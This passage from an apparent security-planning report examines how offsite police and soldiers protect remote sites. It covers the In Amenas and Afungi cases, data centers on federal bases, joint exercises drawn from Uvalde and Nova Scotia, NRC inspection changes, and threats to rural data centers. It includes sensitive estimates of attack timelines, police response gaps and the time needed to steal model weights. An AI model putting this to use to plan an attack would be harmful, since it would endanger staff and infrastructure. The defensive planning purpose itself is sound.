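| About 15 minutes after the attack began | They control the site and the roughly 800 people in it |
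| 6:55 | Soldiers arrive from a nearby garrison and begin to surround the site |
| January 17 | The army fires on vehicles in which the attackers are moving hostages, and many hostages die |
| January 18 | Attackers set off a bomb in the processing area, killing more hostages |
| January 19 | The army retakes the last part of the site |

Forty workers and other innocent people died, five of them Statoil employees. The army killed 29 attackers and captured three.

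The state's forces responded quickly for a rural area. Some gendarmes were there when the shooting began, and they fought for at least 45 minutes and saved everyone on the bus. The army took 68 minutes to arrive, but the attackers needed only 15, so the soldiers came 53 minutes too late and faced a siege with hundreds of hostages. If response and delay times had each varied by 30 percent, the site would have needed to delay the attackers for about two hours to have a 90 percent chance of the soldiers arriving in time, but its gate was open.

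Statoil's *Publication of the investigation report on the In Amenas terrorist attack* (2013) concluded that the army had neither detected the attackers nor stopped them from reaching the plant. The site's own defenses could not withstand or delay an attack on that scale and "relied on military protection working effectively". Neither Statoil nor the joint venture had imagined a large armed force reaching the fence. The investigators thought the companies could not have prevented the attack, but questioned how much the companies had relied on the army.

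The companies also knew very little about the protection they relied on. They had no direct communication with the army about its resources or plans, and they did not track where and when the gendarmes patrolled, so they could not judge whether a patrol was likely to spot an attack (IBTimes UK). The gendarmes could not patrol without borrowing jeeps and drivers from the company, according to The Guardian's *In Amenas murders* (2015). A planner who had asked for a month of patrol records might have discovered both problems.

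The companies had also not finished the work inside the fence. In 2009 the joint venture decided to strengthen the site after a rise in bombings in Algeria. According to Statoil's report, quoted by Energy Voice, the upgrades ran between six months and several years late. Workers repeatedly put off completing the concrete vehicle barriers, and the electronic access system was delivered but never installed. The coroner found another error in the risk assessment. It combined the chance of a terrorist attack with the chance of damage to a pipeline, and the resulting score was too low to cause alarm.

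Statoil's conclusion that the companies could not have prevented the attack is fair in that unarmed guards could not have stopped 32 gunmen. It is less convincing about the number of deaths, because a closed gate, finished barriers and a few more minutes' warning might have let more people hide or escape. Thomas (2013), in *In Amenas Attack*, objects in particular to the report's view that companies should not be expected to have specific warning of such attacks. He points out that the attackers must have watched the plant beforehand, and that the companies might have heard about this surveillance if they had built better contacts with local people.

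The In Amenas siege also shows that soldiers and owners may want different things. The companies wanted the hostages out alive, but the army attacked without negotiating and killed some of the hostages, although the coroner held the terrorists responsible for all the deaths. An owner who depends on an army should assume that the army will decide how a siege ends.

Statoil sent its staff back only after the joint venture had added physical barriers at all its operating plants in Algeria and reorganized its security (Statoil (2014)). Statoil also kept talking to the Algerian authorities about protection, because the army was still responsible for the desert outside the plants.

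### Afungi, Mozambique, 2021

In August 2020 the French energy company Total, now TotalEnergies, signed a memorandum with the Mozambican government on protecting its $20 billion gas project at Afungi, on the country's northern coast, from a local insurgency. A Joint Task Force of Mozambican troops would guard the project with logistical support from Total, and the troops were to follow the Voluntary Principles on human rights.

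On March 24, 2021, Total announced that it would resume construction, which it had suspended after attacks nearby, because the government had promised a secure zone 25 kilometers wide around the site. Insurgents attacked the town of Palma, inside that zone, the same day. The task force held the gas site but not the town. Civilians fled toward the company's compound, and Total evacuated about 2,500 civilians and employees by sea and air, according to SourceMaterial's *Don’t look back or we’ll shoot*. POLITICO reporters later counted 1,354 civilians killed, including 55 project workers, by going house to house (Skai.gr's *TotalEnergies* (2026)). In April the company withdrew its staff and suspended its contracts, while the soldiers stayed.

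The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR) alleges in a complaint that task force soldiers detained civilians at the site between July and September 2021, and tortured and killed dozens of them. Survivors told POLITICO that they had gone to the soldiers for protection from the fighting. The soldiers locked them in shipping containers by the company's gatehouse. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit's leader said his mission was to protect "the project of Total".

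Two sets of French proceedings have followed. In the first, survivors of the attack on Palma and relatives of the dead accuse the company of failing to protect its subcontractors and failing to help people in danger. Prosecutors opened a judicial investigation in 2025. In the second, the ECCHR filed a complaint in November 2025 with France's anti-terrorism prosecutor, who also handles war crimes. According to Friends of the Earth Europe, the complaint accuses the company of complicity in war crimes, torture and enforced disappearance by financing and equipping the task force.

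The company denies the accusations. It says that it had no information about the events in the containers, that its employees were away from April until November 2021, and that it is not responsible for the actions of government troops. It also asked the Mozambican authorities to investigate (Hajdari 2025), and they have opened an inquiry. The company also denies the accusations about Palma.

No court appears to have ruled on these allegations by early December 2026. The complicity case depends on what the company knew. A lawyer quoted by Channel Africa explained that, under French law, an accomplice must have known that a crime had happened or was likely, and must have helped make it possible. The lawyer says internal documents show that the company knew of earlier allegations of abuse by Mozambican forces and kept supporting them. Channel Africa also reports that a study commissioned by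 the company had warned that paying the soldiers could make it legally liable for abuses. The company's absence from the site partly supports the argument that it did not know of the abuses, but it also means that nobody from the company was watching the soldiers it supported.

The dispute has grown since the project restarted in January 2026. In June, allAfrica's *La reprise du projet mené par TotalEnergies dans le Cabo Delgado* (2026) found high hopes among local people, along with many unsettled claims. In September, Skai.gr reported an allegation that the company had refused to help evacuate civilians from Palma. In December, Martial's *Mozambique : TotalEnergies doit faire cesser les violences contre les femmes* (2026), written for a campaign group, described new accounts of sexual assaults on women around the project.

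At Afungi, the soldiers kept the insurgents out of the gas site, which was the agreement's main purpose. The agreement did not keep the town's residents safe, and the company may have to answer in court for what the soldiers did while protecting its property. An owner that pays or equips soldiers needs its own people or an independent monitor on the ground for as long as the support continues, and should end the support if it can't keep them there.

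### Data centers on federal land

Companies can also get closer to armed guards by building on federal land, though the US government did not offer the land for that purpose. An executive order of July 2025 directed the Energy Department, the Pentagon and other agencies to make federal land available for private data centers. The Energy Department chose four sites with a history of nuclear work, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. In October the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres on five bases. The Army has since sought developers for bases including Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah.

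The public announcements emphasize land, electricity and faster permits. The developer pays for and runs the buildings. The executive order makes leases on military land "subject to security and force protection considerations", which protects the base from its tenant. Neither the order nor the announcements commit soldiers or federal guards to defend a tenant's building. An individual lease could add such a commitment, but the public may never see the lease.

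Who responds depends partly on the legal status of the land, which can vary between parcels on the same base. Under exclusive federal jurisdiction, military police and federal agents enforce the law, and the sheriff generally cannot. Under concurrent jurisdiction, either can. On land that the government merely owns, the sheriff has much the same role as on private land. The position of the fence also matters. If the base moves its fence so that the data center is outside, the tenant's staff can come and go easily, but the tenant loses most of the benefit of having a base around it.

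The Posse Comitatus Act is less of an obstacle inside the fence of a base, because a commander may use troops to keep order there and remove intruders. The administration has recently stretched this power by declaring large areas around some bases, including Fort Bliss, "national defense areas" where soldiers may arrest trespassers. The Justice Department defended the practice in a 2026 memo, which Cushing and Masnick criticize in *posse comitatus* as a way around the act. Such an area could help a data center inside it, but soldiers have no duty to arrest intruders at a private building, and courts may yet narrow the power.

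Suppose the hypothetical data center from the earlier calculation, with 12 minutes of delay, moves onto a base where a patrol can reach it in an average of eight minutes. With the same sensors and the same 30 percent spread, the probability of interruption rises from 0.05 to 0.70. If the patrol has no orders to respond, and the deputy has to wait five minutes at the main gate for an escort, the probability falls to about 0.03. The difference between these two cases is an instruction that the base commander can give or withdraw.

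Even with that instruction, the patrol may be two people with rifles who also have a flight line or an ammunition store to protect. If the data center is attacked, a commander may lock down the base and keep everyone at their posts in case the attack is a distraction. The commander would have a stronger reason to defend the tenant if its computers did military work, but that work might also make the building a more attractive target for a foreign enemy.

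Energy Department sites have their own armed guards, who work for contractors and are authorized by federal law to protect the department's property. Their first duty is to nuclear material. In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences at the Y-12 weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reached the outside wall of the building that stores highly enriched uranium. The department's inspector general found that some equipment had been broken for months and that guards had responded ineptly to the alarms. The same kind of force might not do any better at protecting a tenant's server hall a few miles away.

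Before signing a lease on a base, the tenant should ask for written answers to these questions. Who responds to an alarm at 3 a.m., and do they have orders to enter the building? What happens to those orders when the base locks down or its troops deploy abroad? Can the sheriff's tactical team get through the gate without waiting, and does it have any authority inside? If the lease doesn't answer these questions, the tenant should calculate its response time from the nearest available sheriff's deputy, as it would for a site outside the base.

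## Joint exercises and command during an attack

Police who respond to a remote site are usually less prepared than the airmen who failed the drill at Malmstrom. They come from several agencies, may never have met, and may first see the buildings during the attack. A site that depends on them needs joint exercises, both to train the responders and to check the figures in its calculations.

### A year of exercises

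The NRC's tests of reactor guards are a good model for joint exercises. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, inspectors in 2025 first walked around each site, then worked through attacks on a mock-up of it, and finally ran a live exercise against a mock attack force. That order suits police too, because the early steps are cheap and reveal many of the faults.

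The program below is for the hypothetical pumping station, where the sheriff expects eight officers with rifles to reach the gate within 90 minutes. The limits in the last column are suggestions.

| Step | What happens | What to measure | When to change the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: site tours | Deputies, dispatchers and the tactical team walk the site, some of them at night | Share of current staff who have visited in the past year | Some night shift has nobody who knows the site |
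| January: maps and hazards | A deputy who has never visited uses the map to guide another to a named door | Wrong turns, missing gates and tracks, minutes taken | The map omits a way in or out, or leads the deputy into live equipment |
| March: radio tests | Officers from each agency call from every building, then all try to talk at once | Dead spots; seconds to get an urgent message through | An agency can't hear the commander, or an urgent message takes more than 15 seconds |
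| May: tabletop exercise | The people who would be on duty talk through an attack while an organizer adds problems | Minutes to agree on a commander; decisions that nobody owns | Two people claim command, or two agencies are counting on the same team |
| September: night call-out drill | The dispatcher calls the responders without notice, and they drive at normal speed | When the first, fourth and eighth officers arrive, and when they are ready to move | Fewer than eight come, or the eighth takes over 90 minutes after an allowance for slower driving |
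| October: full exercise | Guards, deputies and the tactical team face mock attackers | Time from alarm to interruption; time from assembly to first move; mistaken shootings | The attackers finish first, or anyone "shoots" a guard or a fellow officer |

A small county can manage this. Suppose 18 people spend two hours on the tour and briefing, four spend three hours on radio tests, eight spend four hours on the tabletop exercise, eight spend three hours on the call-out drill, and twelve spend eight hours on the full exercise. That adds up to 200 hours, the same as the overtime the owner offered in the sample agreement.

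The county also needs police cover while its officers take part in an exercise. During the NRC's live exercises, the plant's normal guard shift keeps protecting the site while a second group of guards fights the mock attackers. On-duty deputies should likewise stay on patrol while off-duty officers take part. One person's only job during the exercise should be to check that no participant has a loaded weapon.

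A poor result should change the site's figures immediately. If only six officers answer the September call and the last takes 110 minutes, the site did not achieve effective arrival, and averaging the result with last year's does not change that. Until the tactical commander decides that six are enough or the sheriff finds a second agency, the owner should plan as though the tactical team were unavailable.

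### Uvalde, 2022

Even when enough officers arrive, they may not act. On May 24, 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Critical Incident Review* (2024) gives the timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:33 a.m. | The gunman enters the school, starts shooting and within a minute is inside two connected classrooms |
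| By 11:36 | Eleven officers are in the building. Five run toward the classrooms, shrapnel hits two officers, and everyone retreats to cover |
| 11:38 to 12:21 p.m. | Officers evacuate other rooms, try to negotiate and ask for more equipment |
| 12:21 | The gunman fires four more shots. Officers line up outside the classrooms, then go looking for keys |
| About 12:36 | They find a set of keys that works, then wait to see whether a sniper or a drone can spot the gunman |
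| 12:48 | Border Patrol agents and sheriffs' deputies open a classroom door |
| About 12:50 | They kill the gunman |

The department counted 77 minutes between the first officers' arrival and the gunman's death, and it called the delay in entering the rooms the most significant failure. After their first attempts to enter, officers began treating the gunman as a barricaded suspect, someone police can safely surround and wait out, even though dispatchers had confirmed that children were in the rooms.

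Under school district policy, the district's police chief was in command. He had thrown away his radios on the way in because he thought he wouldn't need them, and he repeatedly told officers to hold off while others cleared nearby rooms. None of the other leaders effectively challenged him. Nobody set up a command post or an assembly area, so officers who arrived later had to guess what was happening. Some thought the gunman was already dead, or that the chief was in the room with him. Police cars blocked the streets that ambulances needed. Most of the officers had never trained with the other agencies there.

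The failures of command in Uvalde could happen anywhere, although a remote industrial site is more likely to have too few officers than too many, and its steel doors may require the keys and tools that officers in Uvalde may not have needed. Planners usually calculate response time only until enough responders have assembled, but in Uvalde enough officers were there within minutes and they took more than an hour to act. The full exercise should therefore measure how long responders take to move after they assemble, and the planner should add that time to the response time.

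### Nova Scotia, 2020

The killings in Nova Scotia on April 18 and 19, 2020 took place in conditions closer to those at a remote site. A gunman dressed as a Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) officer and driving a replica police car killed 22 people over about 13 hours, beginning in Portapique, a small coastal community with few streetlights. Canada and Nova Scotia set up a public inquiry, the Mass Casualty Commission, to examine the killings and the RCMP's response.

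| Time | Event | Minutes from first call |
|---|---|---|
| 10:01 p.m. | A woman tells 911 that a neighbor has shot her husband. She says he has a car marked as a police car but is not an officer | 0 |
| 10:04 | Dispatchers send officers from the Bible Hill area | 3 |
| About 10:26 | The first officers arrive, and three of them soon start searching on foot | 25 |
| 10:28 to 10:40 | The gunman kills three more people | 27 to 39 |
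| 10:41 to 10:45 | He drives out on a track beside a blueberry field | 40 to 44 |
| 10:48 | An officer says on the radio that residents have described another way out | 47 |
| After midnight | The tactical team, based near Halifax, arrives | More than 120 |
| 11:26 a.m. | Officers kill the gunman at a gas station, after he has killed nine more people that morning | 805 |

The first officers in Portapique kept looking for the gunman, whereas those in Uvalde went toward the gunfire but then retreated and stopped trying to reach the shooter. But the Portapique officers were searching an unfamiliar place in the dark. Supervisors could not see where the three officers were, and they held back a second team for fear that the two teams would shoot each other. The supervisors did not know about the track by the blueberry field, and nobody blocked it in time. For much of the night they thought the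 gunman was probably still in Portapique, perhaps dead. The RCMP's helicopter for the region was out of service for maintenance.

The first caller had described the replica car, but the RCMP did not record her information adequately or take proper account of it. A guard's call could be mishandled in the same way. An organizer can test for this during the call-out drill by giving the dispatcher one odd but vital detail, such as attackers in utility company uniforms, and then asking the last officer to arrive what the attackers were wearing.

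The next morning, two officers who had heard that the gunman was wearing an orange vest saw an emergency management worker in a reflective vest. He was beside a police car outside a fire hall that was sheltering evacuees. The officers tried to radio but couldn't get through because of other radio traffic, and they fired at him and missed.

Attackers at an industrial site would probably be a group with a fixed target, which would make them easier to find but more dangerous to approach than the Nova Scotia gunman, who moved alone between homes. The problems with distance, maps and radios would be almost the same. The NPF, the RCMP officers' union, asked the inquiry to recommend an air support strategy for the Atlantic region and better technology for tracking events and working with other agencies. A site owner can't supply a helicopter, but can check the map against aerial photographs and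 ask neighbors about farm tracks.

### Taking command at the gate

Until the police arrive, the site's shift supervisor is in charge. The first officer to arrive then commands the armed response, regardless of seniority, until someone better qualified takes over and announces it on the radio. The U.S. Department of Justice recommends that agencies in a county or region agree in writing on who will command, taking into account each agency's training, experience, equipment and capacity. By those criteria, a sheriff with twenty deputies might hand over command when a state police commander arrives.

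The Uvalde school district had a written rule, but it wasn't enough. The agencies should also agree on when to replace a commander, for instance one who has no working radio or who is inside the building and cannot see the whole response. The department also advises using the Incident Command System, the standard American scheme for assigning roles in an emergency, at ordinary events as well as large tactical ones. Using it at a county fair, for example, would make it more familiar to a sheriff during an attack.

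Guards hand over with a short message, which they should rehearse until they can give it in thirty seconds:

- how many attackers they have seen, with what weapons, and where and when they last saw them
- where each guard is and what he or she is wearing
- who else is inside
- which equipment is live, leaking or likely to release gas
- what the attackers seem to want and how soon they could finish

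Vests help officers recognize guards, but in Nova Scotia a vest made an innocent person look like the suspect. Keeping guards in one place is safer. Unarmed guards should lock themselves in a room the police know about, and armed guards should stay at posts marked on the map and lower their weapons when officers approach. The commander should tell every team where the guards are before it goes in.

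Guards also have to recognize the police, since attackers can buy uniforms and paint a car. The dispatcher can give the control room the number of each patrol car on its way, and guards can call back about any car whose number wasn't given.

The site needs two assembly points in case the attackers are watching one. Both should be out of sight of the buildings and beyond easy rifle range. An officer at each point writes down who has arrived and gives them a job. If the site has only one access road, the owner should build a gravel parking area on it large enough for a dozen vehicles, so that patrol cars don't block ambulances. The first spare officers should go to the other ways out.

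### When to go in without waiting

Since the Columbine school shooting in 1999, American police have trained to go straight toward a gunman who is killing people. The U.S. Department of Justice says stopping the gunman comes before everything else, including the officers' own safety, and officers must be ready to go in even if they have only a handgun.

That rule applies at an industrial site if attackers are shooting workers, but not if four people with rifles are wrecking pumps in an empty building. A lone deputy who walks in will probably be killed, and the attackers will then have a police radio. The deputy can do more good by staying behind cover, reporting what the attackers are doing and watching the road.

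The hardest decision comes when nobody is inside but the damage could kill people elsewhere, as at a reactor or a chlorine store. The commander must make the decision, but relies on the shift supervisor to explain how much time is left and whether the operators could still prevent the harm. The tabletop exercise should include this case so that officers have thought about it before they respond to an attack.

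All of this depends on knowing whether anyone is inside. Control room staff who keep a live list of everyone on site can tell officers immediately. If they can't, officers should assume there are people to save.

### Testing responders who would do the fighting

The NRC's live exercises have tested only the plant's own guards. Inspectors discuss the police's role during the tabletop stage, but no police tactical team has to travel to the plant and defeat the mock attackers. The agency's staff first drafted rules that would let police do the fighting at advanced reactors in the NRC's *Proposed Rule* (2022). They wrote that force-on-force inspections might have to change, but did not work out how.

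The NRC staff noted that police know little about the plant or about the attackers in the design basis threat, and that the owner has little influence over police decisions. The staff's draft would have required owners to offer police recurring training at the plant, including practice against mock attackers as capable as those in the design basis threat. Some of the agency's security staff still thought that relying on police would leave risks that relying on guards would not, but the NRC kept their paper secret.

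Another problem is that an owner can't simulate an attack without arranging it with the sheriff, and a tactical team that knows the date will be waiting at the gate with a full roster. The exercise then tests neutralization but not interruption. To test both, the organizer can use the results of the night call-out drills, picking one of the team's recorded arrival times at random, holding the team at the assembly point until that much time has passed since the alarm, and letting in only as many officers as came that night. If the organizer picks the worst night instead, everyone sees what attackers could do against the team's weakest response.

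Even a good exercise is only one trial, and a defense that fails a quarter of the time has a 42 percent chance of passing three in a row. Annual exercises are better at finding faults than at proving that a plan works, so passing every year shouldn't raise a site's estimated probability of neutralization by much.

### Fewer drills and a different examiner

The NRC is reducing the exercises it requires and its own part in them. Under the June 2026 proposal, reactor guards would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each guard would take part in a force-on-force exercise once every three years instead of every year. Each plant would still hold one full exercise a year. The NRC argues that owners now have mature training programs, that full exercises take the most resources, and that other parts of the program would reveal any decline.

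That may be reasonable for guards who work together every day, although a new guard could go almost three years without a full exercise. It would be a poor model for police, who lack that daily practice at the plant and so need the exercises more.

The change to inspections has been more controversial. A 2005 law requires the NRC to evaluate security at least every three years, using force-on-force exercises, and to limit conflicts of interest that could affect the results. In February 2026, NRC staff proposed running two exercises in each inspection and letting owners write the scenarios, subject to approval. The staff thought a single exercise could end quickly or test only one kind of attack, according to the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026).

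On April 3 the commissioners announced that they would go further. Under their decision memo, the NRC will keep running a single exercise per inspection until the current cycle ends in 2028, and will also inspect one run by the owner. After that, it will only observe one owner-run exercise. It also plans to stop supplying the mock attackers and the laser equipment that simulates gunfire. The staff must explain the transition by June 2028.

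Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the decision in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said that involving owners will make the mock attacks more realistic because they know their plants better than the agency does, and that the NRC will still choose the target. The agency will also stop labeling exercises "effective" or "ineffective", which Groom expects will help both sides focus on learning instead of winning. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) adds that the revised security inspections will take about half the resources and that the agency will keep the power to approve scenarios.

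In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compared the new exercises to professional wrestling. He argued that letting plant managers run their own tests creates a conflict of interest that violates the 2005 law. In September, Lyman said the staff had not even offered the commissioners this option. The industry had proposed something similar before the September 11, 2001, attacks, and David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the NRC's tests at the time, called it "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford".

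Lyman has the better case on independence. Groom's point about realism is a good reason to ask owners to help plan the mock attack, which the staff had already proposed. It doesn't justify having owners also run the exercise and recruit the attackers, because owners benefit if the attackers lose. The legal question is less clear, because the law lets the NRC decide what it must do about conflicts of interest.

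Once the NRC stops rating exercises, Congress and the public will no longer get totals of how many received each rating. In 2025 the agency ran 33 exercises at reactors and a fuel plant, and rated two as ineffective and one as marginal. A marginal rating means that the attackers destroyed some of their targets but not a complete set. The NRC's staff conceded that dropping the ratings might make people think owners had become less accountable for fixing problems.

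Groom's argument about learning is stronger for police than for guards. A sheriff who volunteers a tactical team for an exercise won't want a public failing grade, and may not volunteer again after getting one. The owner of a dam or substation can leave out the grade and still keep the test honest by having a tactical team from a county outside the plan play the attackers and choose the target and route, while a dispatch supervisor times the exercise.

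## What this means for data centers in rural counties

A company can put billions of dollars' worth of AI computers in a county with two deputies on patrol, and it mostly decides for itself how to guard them. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had given no sign by April that it wanted new security requirements for data centers. One consultant told the outlet that nobody used to worry about data centers in remote places.

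The owner can use the same method as for any other remote site, but the answers depend on who is likely to attack, and there have been few attacks to learn from.

### Attacks and threats in 2026

The most destructive attacks on data centers in 2026 were acts of war. On March 1, Iranian drones struck Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think tank report, calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on AI-capable data centers and counts three sites. At a House subcommittee hearing on April 29, retired Rear Admiral Mark Montgomery counted two. He wrote in his testimony that one strike did not substantially disrupt services, but that the other left millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi without transport, food delivery or financial services. The third site was probably the one in Bahrain, which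 CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers* lists separately.

A sheriff can do nothing about a military drone. Montgomery thinks Russia and China are more likely to use cyberattacks than missiles against the US mainland, so the strikes are weak evidence of what a rural American site should expect.

Known attacks in the United States have been much smaller. On June 21, a man allegedly entered a fenced substation in Mesa, Arizona (Rossmann, 2026, *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation*). The substation supplies a nearby data center. Authorities say he tried to put a homemade bomb on a circuit breaker, causing an explosion and fire (Corrado, 2026, *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*). *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (Focal News, 2026) adds that he injured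 himself. He faces five felony charges, and the data center may not have been his target.

In a separate case in December, another defendant pleaded guilty to attacking substations and stealing firearms (McClallen, 2026, *Power Grid Attacker Pleads Guilty, Faces Up to 20 Years*). An owner whose site depends on a substation has to plan for an attack on it, whatever the attacker's motive.

A threat can stop work even if no attacker comes. *Written Threat Prompts Evacuation at QTS Construction Site in Fayetteville* (White-Stevens, 2026) reports that builders at a QTS data center site in Fayetteville, Georgia, stopped work on November 18 after someone found a written threat. WSB-TV's *Shooting threat called in at Georgia data center facility* (2026) describes it as a shooting threat made by phone and says managers evacuated part of the campus.

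The most alarming American incidents have targeted people rather than buildings. On April 6, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilor who had voted for a data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Heatmap's *How Worried Should Data Center Developers Be About Violence?* also describes the February arrest of a man in Troy, Illinois, for threatening to shoot a developer's employees. On April 10, a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In May, the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned because of threats over a data center there, according to the Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026).

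These incidents should change how a sheriff protects officials' homes and public meetings. They are weak evidence about the danger to a server hall, and counting them as attacks on data centers would exaggerate that danger.

### How worried to be

*Data Centres Terrorism threat* (2026), by the British terrorism reinsurer Pool Re, finds a "realistic possibility", defined as 40 to 54 percent, that terrorists could have the intent to attack British data centers. The chance of an attack is lower, since many people with the intent never try. The assessment uses intelligence up to January 26, before the Gulf strikes. Its more useful judgments for a planner are that any attacker would very probably be one person or a small group using a simple method, such as fire or a vehicle, and would almost certainly aim at equipment instead of people.

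The other assessment, *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026), comes from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. It argues that AI can harm people without anyone being clearly to blame, and that their anger may then turn toward visible targets, such as data centers, substations and the local officials who approve them. Veilleux-Lepage describes the article as theoretical and does not claim to predict how often violence will occur. He told Newsweek that as executives hire bodyguards, attackers move to softer targets. By the same logic, an owner who strengthens the server halls may divert an attacker to the substation or to a county commissioner's house.

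Researchers have found few actual plots. *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), by the Soufan Center, an extremism research group, found hundreds of threatening posts about data centers between July 2025 and July 2026, a small fraction of the opposition it recorded. Most of the direct threats of violence concerned infrastructure. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* points out that the two attacks on homes in April do not establish a movement. *United States and Canada Overview* (2026), by ACLED, a group that counts political violence, recorded close to 75 demonstrations against data centers by early May but described sabotage of the centers only as a potential risk.

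The American Security Project is more worried. It says protesters and anti-AI groups have launched homemade explosives at generators and other outside equipment, but it doesn't describe a particular attack. It also notes that owners rarely report intrusions because no rule requires them to. Many trespasses and some thefts probably stay hidden as a result, but bombings are less likely to because they draw fire crews and reporters.

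Even if attacks are rare, the possible loss can justify some spending on security. The US has more than 4,000 operating data centers, according to ACLED. Suppose ten a year suffered a serious attack, which is far more than the public evidence supports. Each site would then face a risk of about one in 400 a year, or about 5 percent over twenty years. If an attack would cost $500 million, the average loss per site would be $1.25 million a year. That could justify a few guards and better walls, but not a private military force.

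### What the police could stop

The table applies the method to the hypothetical data center in open country, where the first deputy arrives in an average of 25 minutes and the tactical team in 90. The attack times are rough estimates that an owner should replace with measurements.

| Threat | Time attackers need after detection | Could police arrive first? | What offsite response does |
|---|---|---|---|
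| Trespass and protest | Often hours | Usually | Prevents most of the harm |
| Arson | One to five minutes | No | Limits the damage, if it lets firefighters in sooner |
| Gunfire at electrical equipment from outside the fence | Seconds to 20 minutes | Rarely | Mostly investigates |
| Armed entry to damage machines | About 12 minutes | About one time in twenty | Limits harm to staff and later damage |
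| Theft of hardware | About 20 minutes, plus the drive away | Sometimes, on the road | Limits the loss by recovering equipment |
| Theft of model weights | Minutes, or no visit at all | No | Investigates |
| Sabotage by an insider | Seconds | No | Investigates |
| Attack by a small drone | A few minutes | No | Investigates, unless an officer finds the pilot |

Protesters who block a gate usually stay for hours, so a deputy can talk to them, keep the road open for ambulances and call for help if needed. Two deputies can't manage a crowd of two hundred, but organizers often announce the date, which gives the sheriff time to borrow officers. Some protests are over too quickly for deputies to respond. In July, Extinction Rebellion activists in the Netherlands threw balloons of hydrogen peroxide and acetic acid at a Microsoft data center, which takes only seconds.

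Arson is the easiest attack for a lone amateur to carry out. Offsite responders can't prevent it, so the owner has to keep fuel and packing material away from the fence and put walls between generators. The police still matter once a fire starts, because firefighters may refuse to enter until an officer tells them the attacker has gone. If the fire engine takes 20 minutes to arrive and the first deputy takes 25, waiting for the deputy lets the fire burn for an extra five minutes. The owner can shorten that wait with cameras that let the dispatcher see that the arsonist has left.

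Fences don't slow someone shooting at transformers, and at the Metcalf substation the first officers arrived quickly but still too late. Solid walls around the transformers, a spare transformer and backup generators would help a data center more than another patrol car. An owner who plans to rely on generators should check how much of the site the generators can run, because some AI sites may not have backup power for all their computers.

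Armed attackers inside the building would usually finish before a deputy arrived. A late response can still save lives if staff have locked themselves in, and it may save halls the attackers haven't reached if the owner has put each one behind its own doors. To interrupt the service, the attackers would have to know which equipment it depends on, because smashing a few racks is expensive for the owner but may not cause an outage.

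Thieves have to carry away what they steal. A server with eight AI chips can weigh nearly 300 pounds and cost several hundred thousand dollars. If thieves take 20 minutes to break in and load two of these servers, they leave five minutes before the deputy arrives. On a site with one road out, the deputy would pass their van on the way in and could recognize it if someone had described it to the dispatcher. If the van has four people in it, a lone deputy should probably follow it and wait for help before stopping it.

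Construction sites already attract thieves. Police responded to a burglary at a data center site in Loudoun County, Virginia, shortly before 12:30 a.m. on July 31. The next day they stopped a rental truck carrying about $100,000 of copper wire and arrested three men (Oladimeji (2026), in *Three Men Arrested For Stealing Copper Wire From Virginia Data Center*). The police were too late to stop the theft but recovered the wire, which is a good result for a copper theft. But Loudoun County is a prosperous suburb of Washington, and a rural sheriff would have fewer officers to look for the truck.

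Recovery is worth much less for model weights, the numbers that an AI system learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the system, and a thief may have made more copies before being arrested. Copying a terabyte over a ten-gigabit connection takes a little over 13 minutes, about half the deputy's drive. A thief who gets in through the network doesn't need to come to the county. Encryption, strict limits on who can read the weights, and limits on how much data can leave the building work at any hour and don't depend on a deputy arriving.

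An insider with a badge can bypass most of these defenses. American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insider breaches were five times as frequent as outside ones, and notes that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to AI data centers. Pool Re adds that employees could let attackers in, or use their access to a shared building to reach or damage another organization's data. Veilleux-Lepage identifies two kinds of insider that counterterrorism agencies seldom watch for: workers whose jobs AI has taken or devalued, and AI developers who now think their work is wrong. A deputy can arrest an insider only after someone at the site notices what they did.

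A small drone flying at 40 miles an hour covers two miles in three minutes. Police now have some authority to stop drones, but a rural office is unlikely to have a certified officer and the equipment nearby. The owner can put roofs or netting over exposed cooling equipment. Guards can also tell the dispatcher which way the drone left, since the pilot may still be nearby when the deputy arrives.

For nearly all of these threats, the owner's best protection is being able to lose some equipment without interrupting service. Montgomery told the House subcommittee that an internal fault in one Amazon region in October 2025 disrupted banks, airlines and phone companies, and may have cost the world economy billions of dollars in less than a day. If customers can move their work to another site within minutes, an attacker who destroys a data hall gains much less. Bloomberg Government reports that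 companies have had few real opportunities to practice such a switch.

### The counties that host them

Meta announced in December 2024 that it would build a $10 billion data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, which has about 20,000 residents. It expected construction to employ as many as 5,000 workers at its peak. The contested project in Saline Township, part of OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate program, will draw 1.4 gigawatts. The township is small, but its county includes Ann Arbor and has a much larger sheriff's office than most rural counties. An owner comparing sites should therefore consider who is on duty nearby at night, not only the size of the town.

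In the invented county with twenty deputies, a $10 billion project would mean $500 million of investment per deputy. The ordinary ways of setting a sheriff's budget don't work here, because counties tend to add deputies when they gain residents or calls, and a finished data center brings few of either. The $500 million figure doesn't measure risk, since no single attack would destroy the whole project.

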